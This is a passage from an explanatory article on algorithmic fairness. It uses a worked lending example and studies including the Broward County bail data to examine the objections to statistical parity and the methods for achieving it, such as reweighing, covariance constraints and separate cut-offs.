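The CV score is therefore the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the lender, this is 1/6 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.10. A perfect predictor has t = 1 and f = 0, so its CV score is 1/6, or about 0.17. As long as the lender satisfies equalized odds, its CV score will rise as it gets better at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

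The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = f, as Bargh and colleagues also prove. If t = f, a person who would repay is no more likely to get a loan than one who would not, so the model is no better than choosing at random. If the lender approved 36.7% of each group at random, it would still make 330 loans, but only about 147 of the borrowers would repay, compared with 280 under its present model.

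In Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example, one version of the classifier selects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. It satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, but it is in effect a lottery and does not help the bank identify who would repay. A more useful version also selects 30% of each group, including 70% of the people who would repay. It violates equalized odds because it selects 25.6% of the young workers who would not repay and only 10% of the experienced workers who would not.

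An organisation with unequal base rates and a useful model therefore has to give up one of the two criteria, and the proof does not show which. The main reply to this objection is that the difference in base rates may not be real if the labels are biased. The objection is much stronger when the labels are sound, because parity then rules out even a perfect predictor. Hardt and colleagues argue that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it matches the actual outcomes.

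Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that many people reject parity for this reason. He thinks it is better to compare the number of people selected in each group with the number who have the positive label. The lender approves 240 people in group A, where 300 would repay, and 90 in group B, where 100 would repay. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.9, so group B is slightly ahead. If the lender approved 220 and 110 people instead, it would reach parity, but the ratios would be further apart, at 0.73 and 1.1.

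### A lower bound on errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show that parity limits a classifier's accuracy when the two groups have different base rates. They prove that if a classifier satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more.

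The proof is short. Suppose a lender approves a share q of a group in which a share b would repay. If q is larger than b, some approved applicants will not repay, and they make up at least q − b of the group. If q is smaller than b, the lender must refuse at least b − q of the group who would have repaid. Either way, the error rate is at least |q − b|. Under parity q is the same in both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least

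|b₀ − q| + |q − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

For the lender's applicants, the minimum is 16.7 percentage points. The table shows what would happen if the lender could predict repayment perfectly but had to approve both groups at the same rate.

| Common approval rate | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Error rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 100 good borrowers refused | None | 16.7%, 0% |
| 40% | 60 good borrowers refused | 20 loans not repaid | 10%, 6.7% |
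| 50% | None | 50 loans not repaid | 0%, 16.7% |

The error rates add up to 16.7 points in every row, but the total number of errors falls from 100 to 50. A lender that wanted the fewest errors would choose the last row, in which every error is a loan to someone in group B who cannot repay it. Only 5.6% of its decisions would be wrong. Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error rate can look small while the minority's is large.

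The bound is less informative about lenders whose predictions are imperfect. The example lender makes 120 errors in group A and 50 in group B, for error rates of 20% and 16.7%, which sum to 36.7 points. That sum is more than twice the minimum under parity, so a better model could in principle achieve parity with fewer errors than the lender makes now. In Zhao and Gordon's test on the Adult data, training that cut the gap from 0.189 to 0.032 raised the sum of the error rates only from 0.275 to 0.295.

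### Choosing badly within one group

Parity constrains a lender's approval rate in each group but not which applicants it approves. The lender can therefore satisfy parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

An organisation can accidentally choose the wrong members of a group even when it selects both groups at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering while the less talented go into finance, with the pattern reversed in the rest of the population. An organisation that knows nothing about the minority's culture looks for talented people by selecting those who studied economics. It may select equal proportions of both groups, but it chooses the wrong members of the minority. A rule that ignores group membership does not prevent this mistake, because the organisation makes it by treating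 an economics degree as a sign of talent in both groups.

A shortage of data can have the same effect. Hardt and colleagues point out that an organisation with little or no training data on one group may accept unqualified people from that group while accepting qualified people from the other. Suppose the lender's model worked well for group A but could not distinguish between applicants in group B, so the lender approved 110 of them at random. About 37 would repay and 73, or two thirds, would default, compared with about one in eight borrowers in group A. Anyone who saw those default rates might conclude that group B was a bad risk, although under the present model 70 of the 90 borrowers in group B would repay.

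An organisation could also do this on purpose, to build a case against the group. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version in hiring, in which auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but check less carefully that they invite the best ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) observes that people can manipulate several fairness criteria in this way, but parity, which does not use labels, is particularly easy to manipulate.

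Another trick is to choose who within each group receives an offer. A landlord might advertise a flat to members of one group who are looking for a home and to members of another who have just bought one. Both groups would see the advertisement at the same rate, but only the first would be likely to reply.

Supporters of parity can accept all these examples and add further requirements, such as a check on results. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, so an auditor could compare the repayment rates of approved applicants in each group. In the lottery example, these would be about 88% in group A and 33% in group B, which would be a clear warning. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because the present model already has repayment rates of 88% and 78% without any careless selection. The auditor would also have to wait until the loans came due.

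Dwork and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, "fair affirmative action", which combines parity with a rule that similar people within the same group must receive similar treatment. Their method matches each member of the protected group with members of the other group, as closely as possible while spreading the protected group evenly across the whole of the other group. Each member of the protected group then receives the same chances as their matches. If the lender judged similarity by its scores, its strongest applicants in group B would be matched with its strongest in group A, and a lottery within group B would break the rule.

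To reach parity this way, Dwork and colleagues drop the requirement that similar people in different groups be treated similarly. They regard dropping it as the essence of preferential treatment, which many opponents of parity object to.

### Applicants with better claims

Suppose the lender keeps its total at 330 loans and moves 20 of them from group A to group B. If scores are evenly spread within each 20-point band, it has to raise group A's cut-off from 60 to about 63 and lower group B's to about 56. An applicant in group A who scores 62 is then refused, while one in group B who scores 57 gets a loan. If a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, the refused applicant has the better claim and is turned down only because of their group.

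Separate cut-offs also achieve parity with the least loss to a decision's other goals. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. For any given detention rate, the rule that prevents the most crime under parity detains the riskiest people in each group, which generally requires a different cut-off for each group. Without the parity requirement, the best rule is a single cut-off, which they describe as satisfying one important understanding of equality because everyone faces the same standard regardless of race.

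Hedden gives a more general argument that fairness does not require equal selection rates. In the thought experiment, each person receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts heads for each coin labeled above 0.5 and tails for each coin labeled below it. The table shows a case in which the tosses match the labels exactly.

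| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted to land heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The argument runs as follows:

1. The algorithm is perfectly fair. It uses only the relevant fact about each person, takes no account of rooms, and makes the best predictions possible.
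2. It violates statistical parity, because it predicts heads for 60% of the people in room A and 50% of those in room B.
3. A perfectly fair algorithm cannot violate a necessary condition of fairness.

Statistical parity is therefore not necessary for fairness. Hedden tests eleven criteria this way, and the algorithm violates ten of them, including both parts of equalized odds. It satisfies only calibration, which requires that, in each group, the share of people with a given risk score who turn out positive equals that score.

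The two rooms have equal base rates, so this argument does not depend on the conflict described at the start of the section. The rates of positive decisions differ because room A has more people on the positive side of the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the same thing with two simulated populations that have equal average risk. A single cut-off detains more people in the population with more high-risk members.

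The gap in Hedden's example is small enough to pass a tolerance of 0.10 or the four-fifths rule, but other coins would produce a much larger gap. Suppose room A has 15 coins labelled 0.6 and five labelled 0.2, while room B has five labelled 0.8 and 15 labelled 0.4. On average, ten coins land heads in each room, but the algorithm predicts heads for 15 people in room A and only five in room B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.33, which would fail under any ordinary tolerance.

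Hedden's argument concerns predictions, and only secondarily the decisions people make with them. Hedden considers whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group, and leaves open whether it may be unfair to groups in some other way. Hedden also acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, have been the basis of historical oppression and influence the facts that algorithms use. A violation of parity may therefore still be evidence of unfairness, even though it does not amount to unfairness by itself.

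Because predictions are distinct from decisions, the argument is less opposed to parity than it first appears. Hedden thinks that an unjust result may call for changes elsewhere, such as applying different risk cut-offs to different groups when rejecting loans or denying bail. Hedden compares this with a congestion charge that falls heavily on poor drivers. A city could cut income tax for low earners instead of complicating the charge. Similarly, a lender could leave its risk scores alone and adjust who receives loans, which could produce equal selection rates.

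Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example is unlike most real predictions. Someone can measure a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but nobody can observe a 50-year-old's next ten years repeatedly to see how often they die of cancer. A researcher has to follow many similar people and assign the resulting proportion to each of them. Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. A practice that judges people by data about others may therefore have to meet extra conditions about the harm of misclassifying them. Hedden's example does not show that these conditions are unnecessary, because each coin's label describes only that coin.

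The reply exposes a real gap in the argument but does little to support statistical parity in particular. Viganò and colleagues' example of a criterion that might be necessary is equalized odds. Hedden also considers a version in which an algorithm predicts something like loan default, and people are again assigned to rooms at random. If the lender did this with its 900 applicants, the approval rates in the two rooms would probably differ a little. Nobody would think the lender had wronged people because of their room, even though its model relies on other people's repayment records. If judging people by such records is wrong, it wrongs applicants in both rooms, and equal rates would not fix that.

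*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that even calibration, the one criterion that survives Hedden's test, is not necessary for fairness, because people do not generally think that a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfair.

An example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows that calibration is not sufficient for fairness. A dishonest official wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone whose estimated risk of reoffending is above 30%. In each race, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but no white defendant is detained. If a fifth of black defendants are in the 40% group, the detention rates are 20% for black defendants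 and zero for white defendants. A parity test would detect this difference, which is a good reason to keep measuring selection rates even if Hedden is right.

### Making one group worse off and helping nobody

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by taking from the better off without giving anything to the worse off. The lender could level down by cutting its approvals in group A from 240 to 180. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 30%, so the CV score would be zero and the selection ratio 1. Sixty people in group A would lose their loans, and nobody in group B would gain one. If the lender chose the sixty at random from the 240 approved, more than 50 of them would have repaid.

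A lender that fears a penalty for its 10-point gap might prefer to close it by refusing the weakest applicants in group A, since that could be cheaper than lending more in group B. To close the gap without refusing anyone it now approves, it would have to make 30 more loans in group B to people with lower scores, and it might expect to lose money on those loans.

Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising example that can end in the same way. A minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nearly all its members have low credit scores, as do a similar number of people in the majority. A lender has advertisements for two loans, one with better terms than the other, and wants to show the better offer to people with high scores. Suppose it must satisfy parity and also treat people with similar scores alike. Members of the minority must then have the same chance of seeing the better offer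 as low scorers in the majority. Parity requires the majority as a whole to have that chance too, so the lender must in effect treat everyone the same.

The lender could satisfy parity by showing everyone the worse offer. In a population of 1,000, about 800 people with high scores would lose the better terms, and no member of the minority would gain them. The lender could also show everyone the better offer, but parity gives it no reason to prefer that.

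A lender can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds by refusing everyone, and any purely comparative requirement has this weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some people understand fairness as comparative, so they judge how a system treats one group by how it treats another. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on either criterion alone, and it gives no reason to prefer equalized odds to parity.

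Someone who values parity can also reply that equality is only one of the things that matter. On this view, cutting group A's approvals to 180 removes an inequality but is still a bad policy, because it harms 60 people and benefits no one. This reply works for an organisation that can weigh parity against other aims. It helps less if a regulator imposes parity as a fixed rule, because the lender can then comply in whichever way suits it.

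The objection has less force when the number of places is fixed, because a university that admits fewer people from one group will admit more from the other, so somebody gains. It also matters whether the people who lose the positive decision were better off with it. Another version of Bargh and colleagues' mortgage classifier passes 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers. The more useful of the two versions described earlier passes only 30% of each group, but includes as many people who would repay. The higher rates add 880 applicants, none of whom would have repaid on time, so the lower rates are an improvement here.

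A regulator could prevent levelling down by requiring the lender to close the gap without reducing group A's approval rate. But the lender would then have to make more loans, and some of the additional borrowers in group B would probably be unable to repay. This would harm the lender and those borrowers instead of the applicants in group A.

### Costs to other people: bail in Broward County

When a court decides whether to release a defendant before trial, a mistake can harm someone who has no part in the decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure this harm using records from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled them to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled risky.

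The researchers studied 3,377 black and white defendants. They counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own model to predict this from all the recorded facts except race, and it was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. They looked for the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk.

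With a single cut-off, the model would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The positive decision is release, so the selection rates are 60% and 82%, the CV score is 0.22, and the ratio is 0.73. The researchers then required the cut-offs to satisfy each of three fairness criteria. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Requirement | Detained defendants who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
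|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the county applied the parity rule to all 3,377 defendants, it would detain about 1,010 people. Roughly 170 of them would be low risk, meaning that the single cut-off would have released them. The county would release the same number of riskier people in their place. Parity would therefore harm both the low-risk defendants it detained and the victims of the additional crimes.

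These are serious drawbacks, but they depend on how the researchers set up the problem. The 9% increase is relative to a hypothetical rule that considers only public safety, so it does not show that crime would rise above its level under judges' actual decisions. The calculation also assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that detention burdens every defendant equally. It relies on arrests, which may reflect where the police looked for crime as well as who committed it.

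If the county must detain 30% of defendants overall, it can detain fewer black defendants only by detaining more white defendants, and parity would raise the white detention rate from 18% to 30%. Without that requirement, the county could reach parity by detaining 18% of both groups. Many fewer black defendants would be detained, and no more white defendants would be, but there would be more crime by released defendants. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much harm detention does, which the study does not try to settle.

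Courts also have more options than the study considers. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) criticises research of this kind for reducing the judge's options to release or detention, when a judge can also set bail or require a defendant to join a supervised release programme. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves suggest that a county might provide social services to released defendants or replace detention with supervision. If supervision prevented some of the crimes that the model predicts, parity in detention would lead to less additional crime than the table suggests.

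Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, because the results depend on the organisation that uses it. The Broward figures assume that judges would follow the cut-offs exactly. If judges often overruled the algorithm, the rates might not be equal and crime might not rise as estimated.

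*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) considers a college that values both academic preparation and a diverse student body. It argues that common fairness criteria have deep statistical limitations even for decision-makers with such aims. An organisation that wants a particular result, such as more students from one group, may do better to pursue it directly than to adopt a formal criterion and hope it produces that result.

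### What a tolerance or conditional parity would change

Allowing some gap between selection rates weakens the objections that depend on how far the rates have to move. Zhao and Gordon show that the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the size of the gap allowed. If the lender may keep a gap of 0.10, the minimum is 6.7 points instead of 16.7. A tolerance of 0.17 would let even a perfect predictor pass.

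Tolerances also reduce the conflict with equalized odds. If the lender must keep the gap within ε and satisfy equalized odds, then t − f can be at most ε divided by the difference in base rates. A tolerance of 0.10 allows t − f to be as high as 0.6, which is the lender's value, while a tolerance of 0.05 allows only 0.3. The lender still fails the four-fifths rule. With base rates of 50% and 33.3%, that rule allows a true positive rate of at most four times the false positive rate, and the lender's is seven times as high.

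If the rule tolerates some difference in rates, fewer applicants lose loans to people with weaker claims. To pass the four-fifths rule while making the same number of loans, the lender needs to move only five loans, instead of the 20 needed for equal rates. The cut-offs would be about 61 for group A and 59 for group B, so those who lost loans would have scores very close to those who gained them. Most credit scores are so imprecise that it would be hard to argue that the five refused applicants had much better claims.

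A perfect predictor can satisfy conditional parity if a legitimate factor explains why the base rates differ. In the earlier example with income bands, group A had 400 high-income and 200 low-income applicants, and group B had 100 and 200. Suppose that two thirds of high-income applicants and one sixth of low-income applicants would repay in both groups. These proportions produce exactly the base rates in the original table. A perfect predictor would then approve two thirds of each group in the high band and one sixth of each in the low band. It would satisfy both conditional parity and equalized odds, and no applicant would lose a loan because of their group.

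The Broward results fit this pattern, since conditional parity given prior convictions added 4% to violent crime, less than half as much as statistical parity did. However, Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate, and that the requirement has no effect if every factor counts. The smaller increase may simply mean that conditional parity is a weaker requirement. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends conditional parity when other considerations properly affect the decision, and statistical parity when the labels are untrustworthy or a regulation sets the standard.

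Neither change prevents careless selection or levelling down. A lender can pick borrowers at random within each income band of group B and still satisfy conditional parity. It can also pass the four-fifths rule by approving 15 fewer people in group A and no more in group B, giving rates of 37.5% and 30%. To prevent this, an organisation needs separate requirements, such as a check on how well approved borrowers repay and a limit on how far either group's rate may fall.

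## Building a system that meets the chosen measure

A lender that has chosen a measure and a limit can change the data it trains its model on, the way it trains the model, or the decisions it makes from the model's scores. Changing the decisions gives it the most control over the final approval rates. Methods that act earlier often equalise some average across the groups, whereas statistical parity depends on the share of each group that scores above the cut-off.

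### Changing the training data

Reweighing, proposed by Kamiran and Calders, leaves every record intact but makes some records count for more than others. An applicant's weight is the share of people who would have the same group and label if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. If Y is the label and G the group,

w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

A third of the lender's 900 applicants belong to group B, and 44.4% of all applicants would repay. If repayment were independent of group, group B would have 133.3 applicants who would repay. It has only 100, so each of them receives a weight of 1.33.

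| | Actual number | Number under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, would repay | 100 | 133.3 | 1.33 |
| Group B, would not repay | 200 | 166.7 | 0.83 |
| Group A, would repay | 300 | 266.7 | 0.89 |
| Group A, would not repay | 300 | 333.3 | 1.11 |

After weighting, the base rate is 44.4% in both groups, so the CV score of the labels is zero. The lender then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records. The lender needs to know each person's group to calculate the weights, but not to use the finished model.

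For learning programs that do not accept weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest copying and deleting records until the four categories reach the sizes in the third column. One version, "preferential sampling", copies and deletes borderline cases first. Another method, "massaging", changes the labels themselves. The lender would rank its applicants with a preliminary model. It would then have to give positive labels to the 34 highest-ranked members of group B with negative labels, and negative labels to the 34 lowest-ranked members of group A with positive labels.

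Kamiran and Calders altered only the training data and tested the resulting models on untouched records. On the Adult data, preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's gap between men and women from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The gap fell from 17.9 points to 0.1 for a method that classifies people by their seven most similar neighbours. Reweighing kept accuracy high but generally achieved a worse balance between accuracy and the gap than massaging or preferential sampling. Nearly all the combinations they tried did better than deleting sex and the attributes most closely correlated with it.

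Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced decisions. Suppose group B's records contained so little useful information that the lender's model gave every member a 44% chance of repaying. Its estimates for group A also averaged 44%, but ranged from 10% to 90%. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender would approve some of group A and nobody in group B.

Reweighing also makes more sense when the labels are biased. If they came from loan officers who underrated group B, the weights would partly correct the officers' mistakes. But the lender's labels record actual repayment, so reweighing would give its model the wrong base rate for both groups.

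### Changing the training: naive Bayes

Calders and Verwer's *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* builds the requirement into the model. One approach changes the model's probability of a positive decision. Another trains a separate model for each group and then balances the two. A third assumes that every person has an unrecorded, unbiased label and infers these labels with expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating them and refitting the model to the estimates.

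The version with two models became a standard point of comparison. The lender would train one naive Bayes classifier on group A and another on group B. Each starts from its group's counts of positive and negative labels and then takes account of the applicant's recorded facts. The balancing procedure, as Kamishima and colleagues describe it, adjusts only the starting counts:

1. Apply both models and calculate the CV score of their decisions. Stop once the score is close to zero.
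2. If the models approve fewer people than have positive labels in the data, raise group B's positive count and lower its negative count by 1% of group A's negative count. For the lender, the first such step would change group B's counts from 100 and 200 to 103 and 197.
3. Otherwise, lower group A's positive count and raise its negative count by 1% of group B's positive count. Group A's counts would go from 300 and 300 to 299 and 301.
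4. Update the models and return to the first step.

The second and third steps keep the total number of approvals close to the number of positive labels, so the lender cannot close the gap by approving far fewer people.

Kamishima and colleagues found that this procedure balanced fairness and accuracy better than other methods, including some that impose fairness more explicitly. They explain that many methods equalise the model's estimated probabilities across groups, as if the lender would decide each case by a lottery with those odds. In the example above, such a lottery would approve 44% of each group, but a lender with a cut-off of 50% approves nobody in group B. The estimates may also be wrong because the model is too simple. Calders and Verwer's procedure avoids both problems by checking the actual decisions in every round. When Kamishima and colleagues altered two other methods to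 do the same, those methods became much fairer.

### Changing the training: limits on covariance

Most modern training programs adjust a model in small steps, each in a direction that reduces its errors. The p%-rule is hard to include in this process because the ratio changes only in jumps, so most small steps leave it unchanged and give the program no direction to follow. The rule also makes the problem non-convex, which means the program may settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

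Zafar and colleagues therefore limit a different quantity, the covariance between a person's group and their signed distance from the cut-off. The distance is positive for people the model approves and negative for those it refuses. If m₀ and m₁ are the average distances in the comparison and protected groups, the covariance is

π(1 − π)(m₀ − m₁),

where π is again the protected group's share of the pool. This is the covariance from the section on the CV score, with distances in place of decisions. The program looks for the model with the smallest loss (a measure of its errors) whose covariance lies between −c and c. For logistic regression and similar models, the problem remains convex, so the program can find the best solution. A smaller c generally brings the selection rates closer together and reduces accuracy.

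The lender's scores show how rough this substitute can be. If they are evenly spread within each 20-point band, they average 50 in group A and 47 in group B, so the covariance is 2/9 × 3 = 0.67. If training raised every score in group B by 3 points, the covariance would be zero. At a cut-off of 60, group B's approval rate would rise from 30% to 34.5%, still below group A's 40%. At a cut-off of 40, where both groups originally had a rate of 60%, group B's would rise to 64.5%. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not imply parity. The original scores at a cut-off of 40 are a counterexample to their claim that parity implies a covariance of about zero.

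In their experiments, lower covariance brought the two groups' rates of positive predictions closer together. This held for both the Adult data and the records of 41,188 clients of a bank, where a positive prediction meant that a client would open a term deposit. They treated bank clients aged 25 to 60 as the protected group. An ordinary logistic regression gave a positive prediction to only 6% of these clients, compared with 25% of younger and older ones.

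However, the constraints affected people differently in the two datasets. In the Adult data, women gained positive predictions and men lost them. In the bank data, the constrained models only took positive predictions away from younger and older clients, which is levelling down. Group size helps to explain this. Only 1,978 clients were outside the 25 to 60 range, so changing one of their predictions moved their group's rate about 20 times as far as changing one for a client inside it. The program could therefore meet the constraint with fewer changes by rejecting some of the small group than by accepting many more of the large one.

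Zafar and colleagues point out that a bank might rather find new customers than lose existing ones. They offer a version of the method that prevents anyone in the favoured group from losing a positive prediction. In their tests, it gave more positive predictions to both groups but was less accurate at the same selection ratio.

A newer method follows the p%-rule more closely. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replace the jump from refusal to approval with a smooth curve that rises steeply from 0 to 1 near the cut-off. Someone far above the cut-off therefore counts as about one approval, however high their score, whereas covariance gives extra weight to extreme scores. If everyone's value on the curve is within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap calculated from the curve is at most ε, the real gap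 is at most ε + γ. In their experiments, a common S-shaped curve left the actual ratio well below the required one. When they made the curve 50 times steeper, the two ratios matched closely. The drawback of this method is that the problem is no longer convex.

### Changing the decisions

The most direct method is to keep the lender's scores and change who receives a loan. If the total stays at 330 loans, the lender makes each change by refusing the lowest-scoring approved applicant in group A and approving the highest-scoring refused applicant in group B.

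To estimate the cost, suppose that in both groups someone with a score of 60 has a 50% chance of repaying, and that each additional point raises that chance by 2 percentage points.

| Approvals moved | Approved (A, B) | Approval rates (A, B) | CV score | Selection ratio | Expected loss of repaid loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240, 90 | 40%, 30% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 235, 95 | 39.2%, 31.7% | 0.075 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
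| 10 | 230, 100 | 38.3%, 33.3% | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 220, 110 | 36.7%, 36.7% | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |

Moving the 20 approvals needed for exact parity reduces expected repayments by 16 times as much as moving the five needed for the four-fifths rule, because each move involves a larger gap in the chance of repaying between the person who loses an approval and the person who gains it. Allowing a modest departure from parity therefore avoids most of the loss.

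If the lender chose the 20 people in each group at random rather than by their ranking, it would lose about 15 repaid loans instead of one or two. Kamiran and Calders likewise found that, on the Adult data, adjusting cut-offs lost considerably less accuracy than changing predictions at random.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that separate cut-offs for the two groups give the greatest possible accuracy under a limit on either the CV score or the selection ratio. Separate cut-offs were already known to be the best method for exact parity. The best cut-offs usually differ between the two measures, because the limits allow different pairs of approval rates. Separate cut-offs are still the best method if a lender adds the condition that nobody in the protected group loses an approval.

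### Whether the system may use group membership

Separate cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides and to hold the groups to different standards. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by characteristics such as race and sex, so a lender that used them to set cut-offs would take a serious legal risk. The European Court of Justice likewise ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although, as Kamiran and Calders note, men had more car accidents.

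The two naive Bayes models also require the lender to know an applicant's group, in order to choose the right model. Reweighing needs group membership only during training, as does Zafar and colleagues' constraint. Kamiran and Calders prefer methods that need it only then, partly because an organisation may be legally accountable for "reverse discrimination", and partly because they find it contradictory to use group membership to make decisions that are meant to be independent of it.

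Lipton and colleagues argue that withholding group membership from a model when it makes decisions achieves less than it appears to. If the other recorded facts reveal a person's group exactly, a sufficiently flexible model can reconstruct it and in effect apply separate cut-offs to different groups. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat such a model as less suspect than one that uses group membership openly.

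More often, the other facts only partly indicate a person's group. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this case with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The men average 11 years of work experience and the women five, and the employer has always hired on experience alone. Hair length is irrelevant to the job but differs between the sexes. A model trained for parity, but unable to use sex when making decisions, came close to equal hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom the original model would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the original model would have rejected.

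This objection is strong because the method harmed members of the group it was meant to help. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for the same pair of selection rates, a model that cannot use group membership is never more accurate than separate cut-offs for each group. They add that such methods reward developers for collecting facts that predict group membership but have little to do with the outcome.

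The harm can spread beyond the people in the pool. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a model that achieves parity by favouring people in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman in machine learning would be disadvantaged, and other women would have less reason to enter the field. The paper warns that such a system may amplify the injustice it is meant to address.

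An organisation that may not use group membership in its decisions cannot set separate cut-offs for each group, but it can still train a model for parity. It should then compare the new model's decisions with the old one's, person by person. If the new model rejects members of the protected group whom the old one approved, and does so because of a fact with no plausible connection to the outcome, the organisation should remove that fact from the model's inputs and train it again.

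### Searching among equally accurate models

Some lenders can narrow the gap without giving up any accuracy. The alternative model described earlier did so, with a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 10 and the same 280 repaid loans. Such models can exist because accuracy depends on the total number of errors, while the gap also depends on the kind of error and the group in which it occurs. In any group,

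selection rate = base rate + (wrongly approved − wrongly refused) / group size.

The lender's current model wrongly approves 30 people in group A and wrongly refuses 90, so group A's approval rate is 0.50 − 60/600 = 0.40. In group B it wrongly approves 20 and wrongly refuses 30, so the approval rate is 0.333 − 10/300 = 0.30. The model makes 170 errors, 50 of them wrong approvals and 120 wrong refusals.

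Another model could make the same number of each type of error, 170 in total, but divide them differently between the groups. If all 50 wrong approvals were in group B and all 120 wrong refusals in group A, the approval rates would be 30% for group A and 50% for group B. If all 50 wrong approvals were in group A and the model wrongly refused all 100 good borrowers in group B, the rates would be 55% and 0%. The CV score could therefore be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.55 with the same error totals. It would be zero, which is exact parity, if the model wrongly approved ten more people in group B than it wrongly refused there.

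These models are arithmetically possible, but the lender may not be able to build any of them from its data. The lender also has fewer models to choose from as predictions improve, and if predictions were perfect it would have no choice.

Zafar and colleagues turn the search into a formal problem. Their program first finds the smallest possible loss, L*, and then finds the model with the smallest absolute covariance whose loss is at most

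(1 + γ)L*.

They designed this for the "business necessity" defence in disparate impact law, reasoning that an employer may accept some disparity for the sake of performance but should keep it as small as possible. They suggest γ = 0 for an organisation that will accept no loss of accuracy, but this helps only if several models tie for the smallest training loss, and logistic regression usually has just one such model. A small positive γ is more useful because a slightly larger training loss often barely changes the number of correct decisions.

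For other kinds of model, the lender can train many versions with different random starting points, inputs or settings, discard those noticeably less accurate than the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap. That gap will partly reflect luck, particularly with only 300 applicants in group B, so the lender should measure it again on applicants not used in the search. The effort is small compared with the possible benefit, and under Title VII an employer can lose a case by refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

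### How much accuracy parity costs

The accuracy lost in reaching parity depends on how many decisions must change and how confident the model was about them. Kamiran and Calders' analysis implies that the smallest share of decisions that must change is the smaller group's share of the pool multiplied by the gap in approval rates. For the lender this is 1/3 × 0.10 = 3.3%, or 30 additional approvals in group B. If the lender keeps total approvals at 330, it must change 40 decisions, with 20 more approvals in group B and 20 fewer in the other group.

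The table shows the results of this formula for the data sets used by Zafar and colleagues. Their longer 2019 paper gives the accuracy of logistic regression with one cut-off and with separate cut-offs chosen for parity. The last row of the table shows the accuracy of a model that gives everyone a negative prediction.

| | Adult data | Bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group's share of the pool | 32% | 5% |
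| Selection rates with one cut-off | 26%, 8% | 25%, 6% |
| Smallest share of decisions to change | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy with one cut-off | 84.6% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy with separate cut-offs | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy of refusing everyone | 75.2% | 88.7% |

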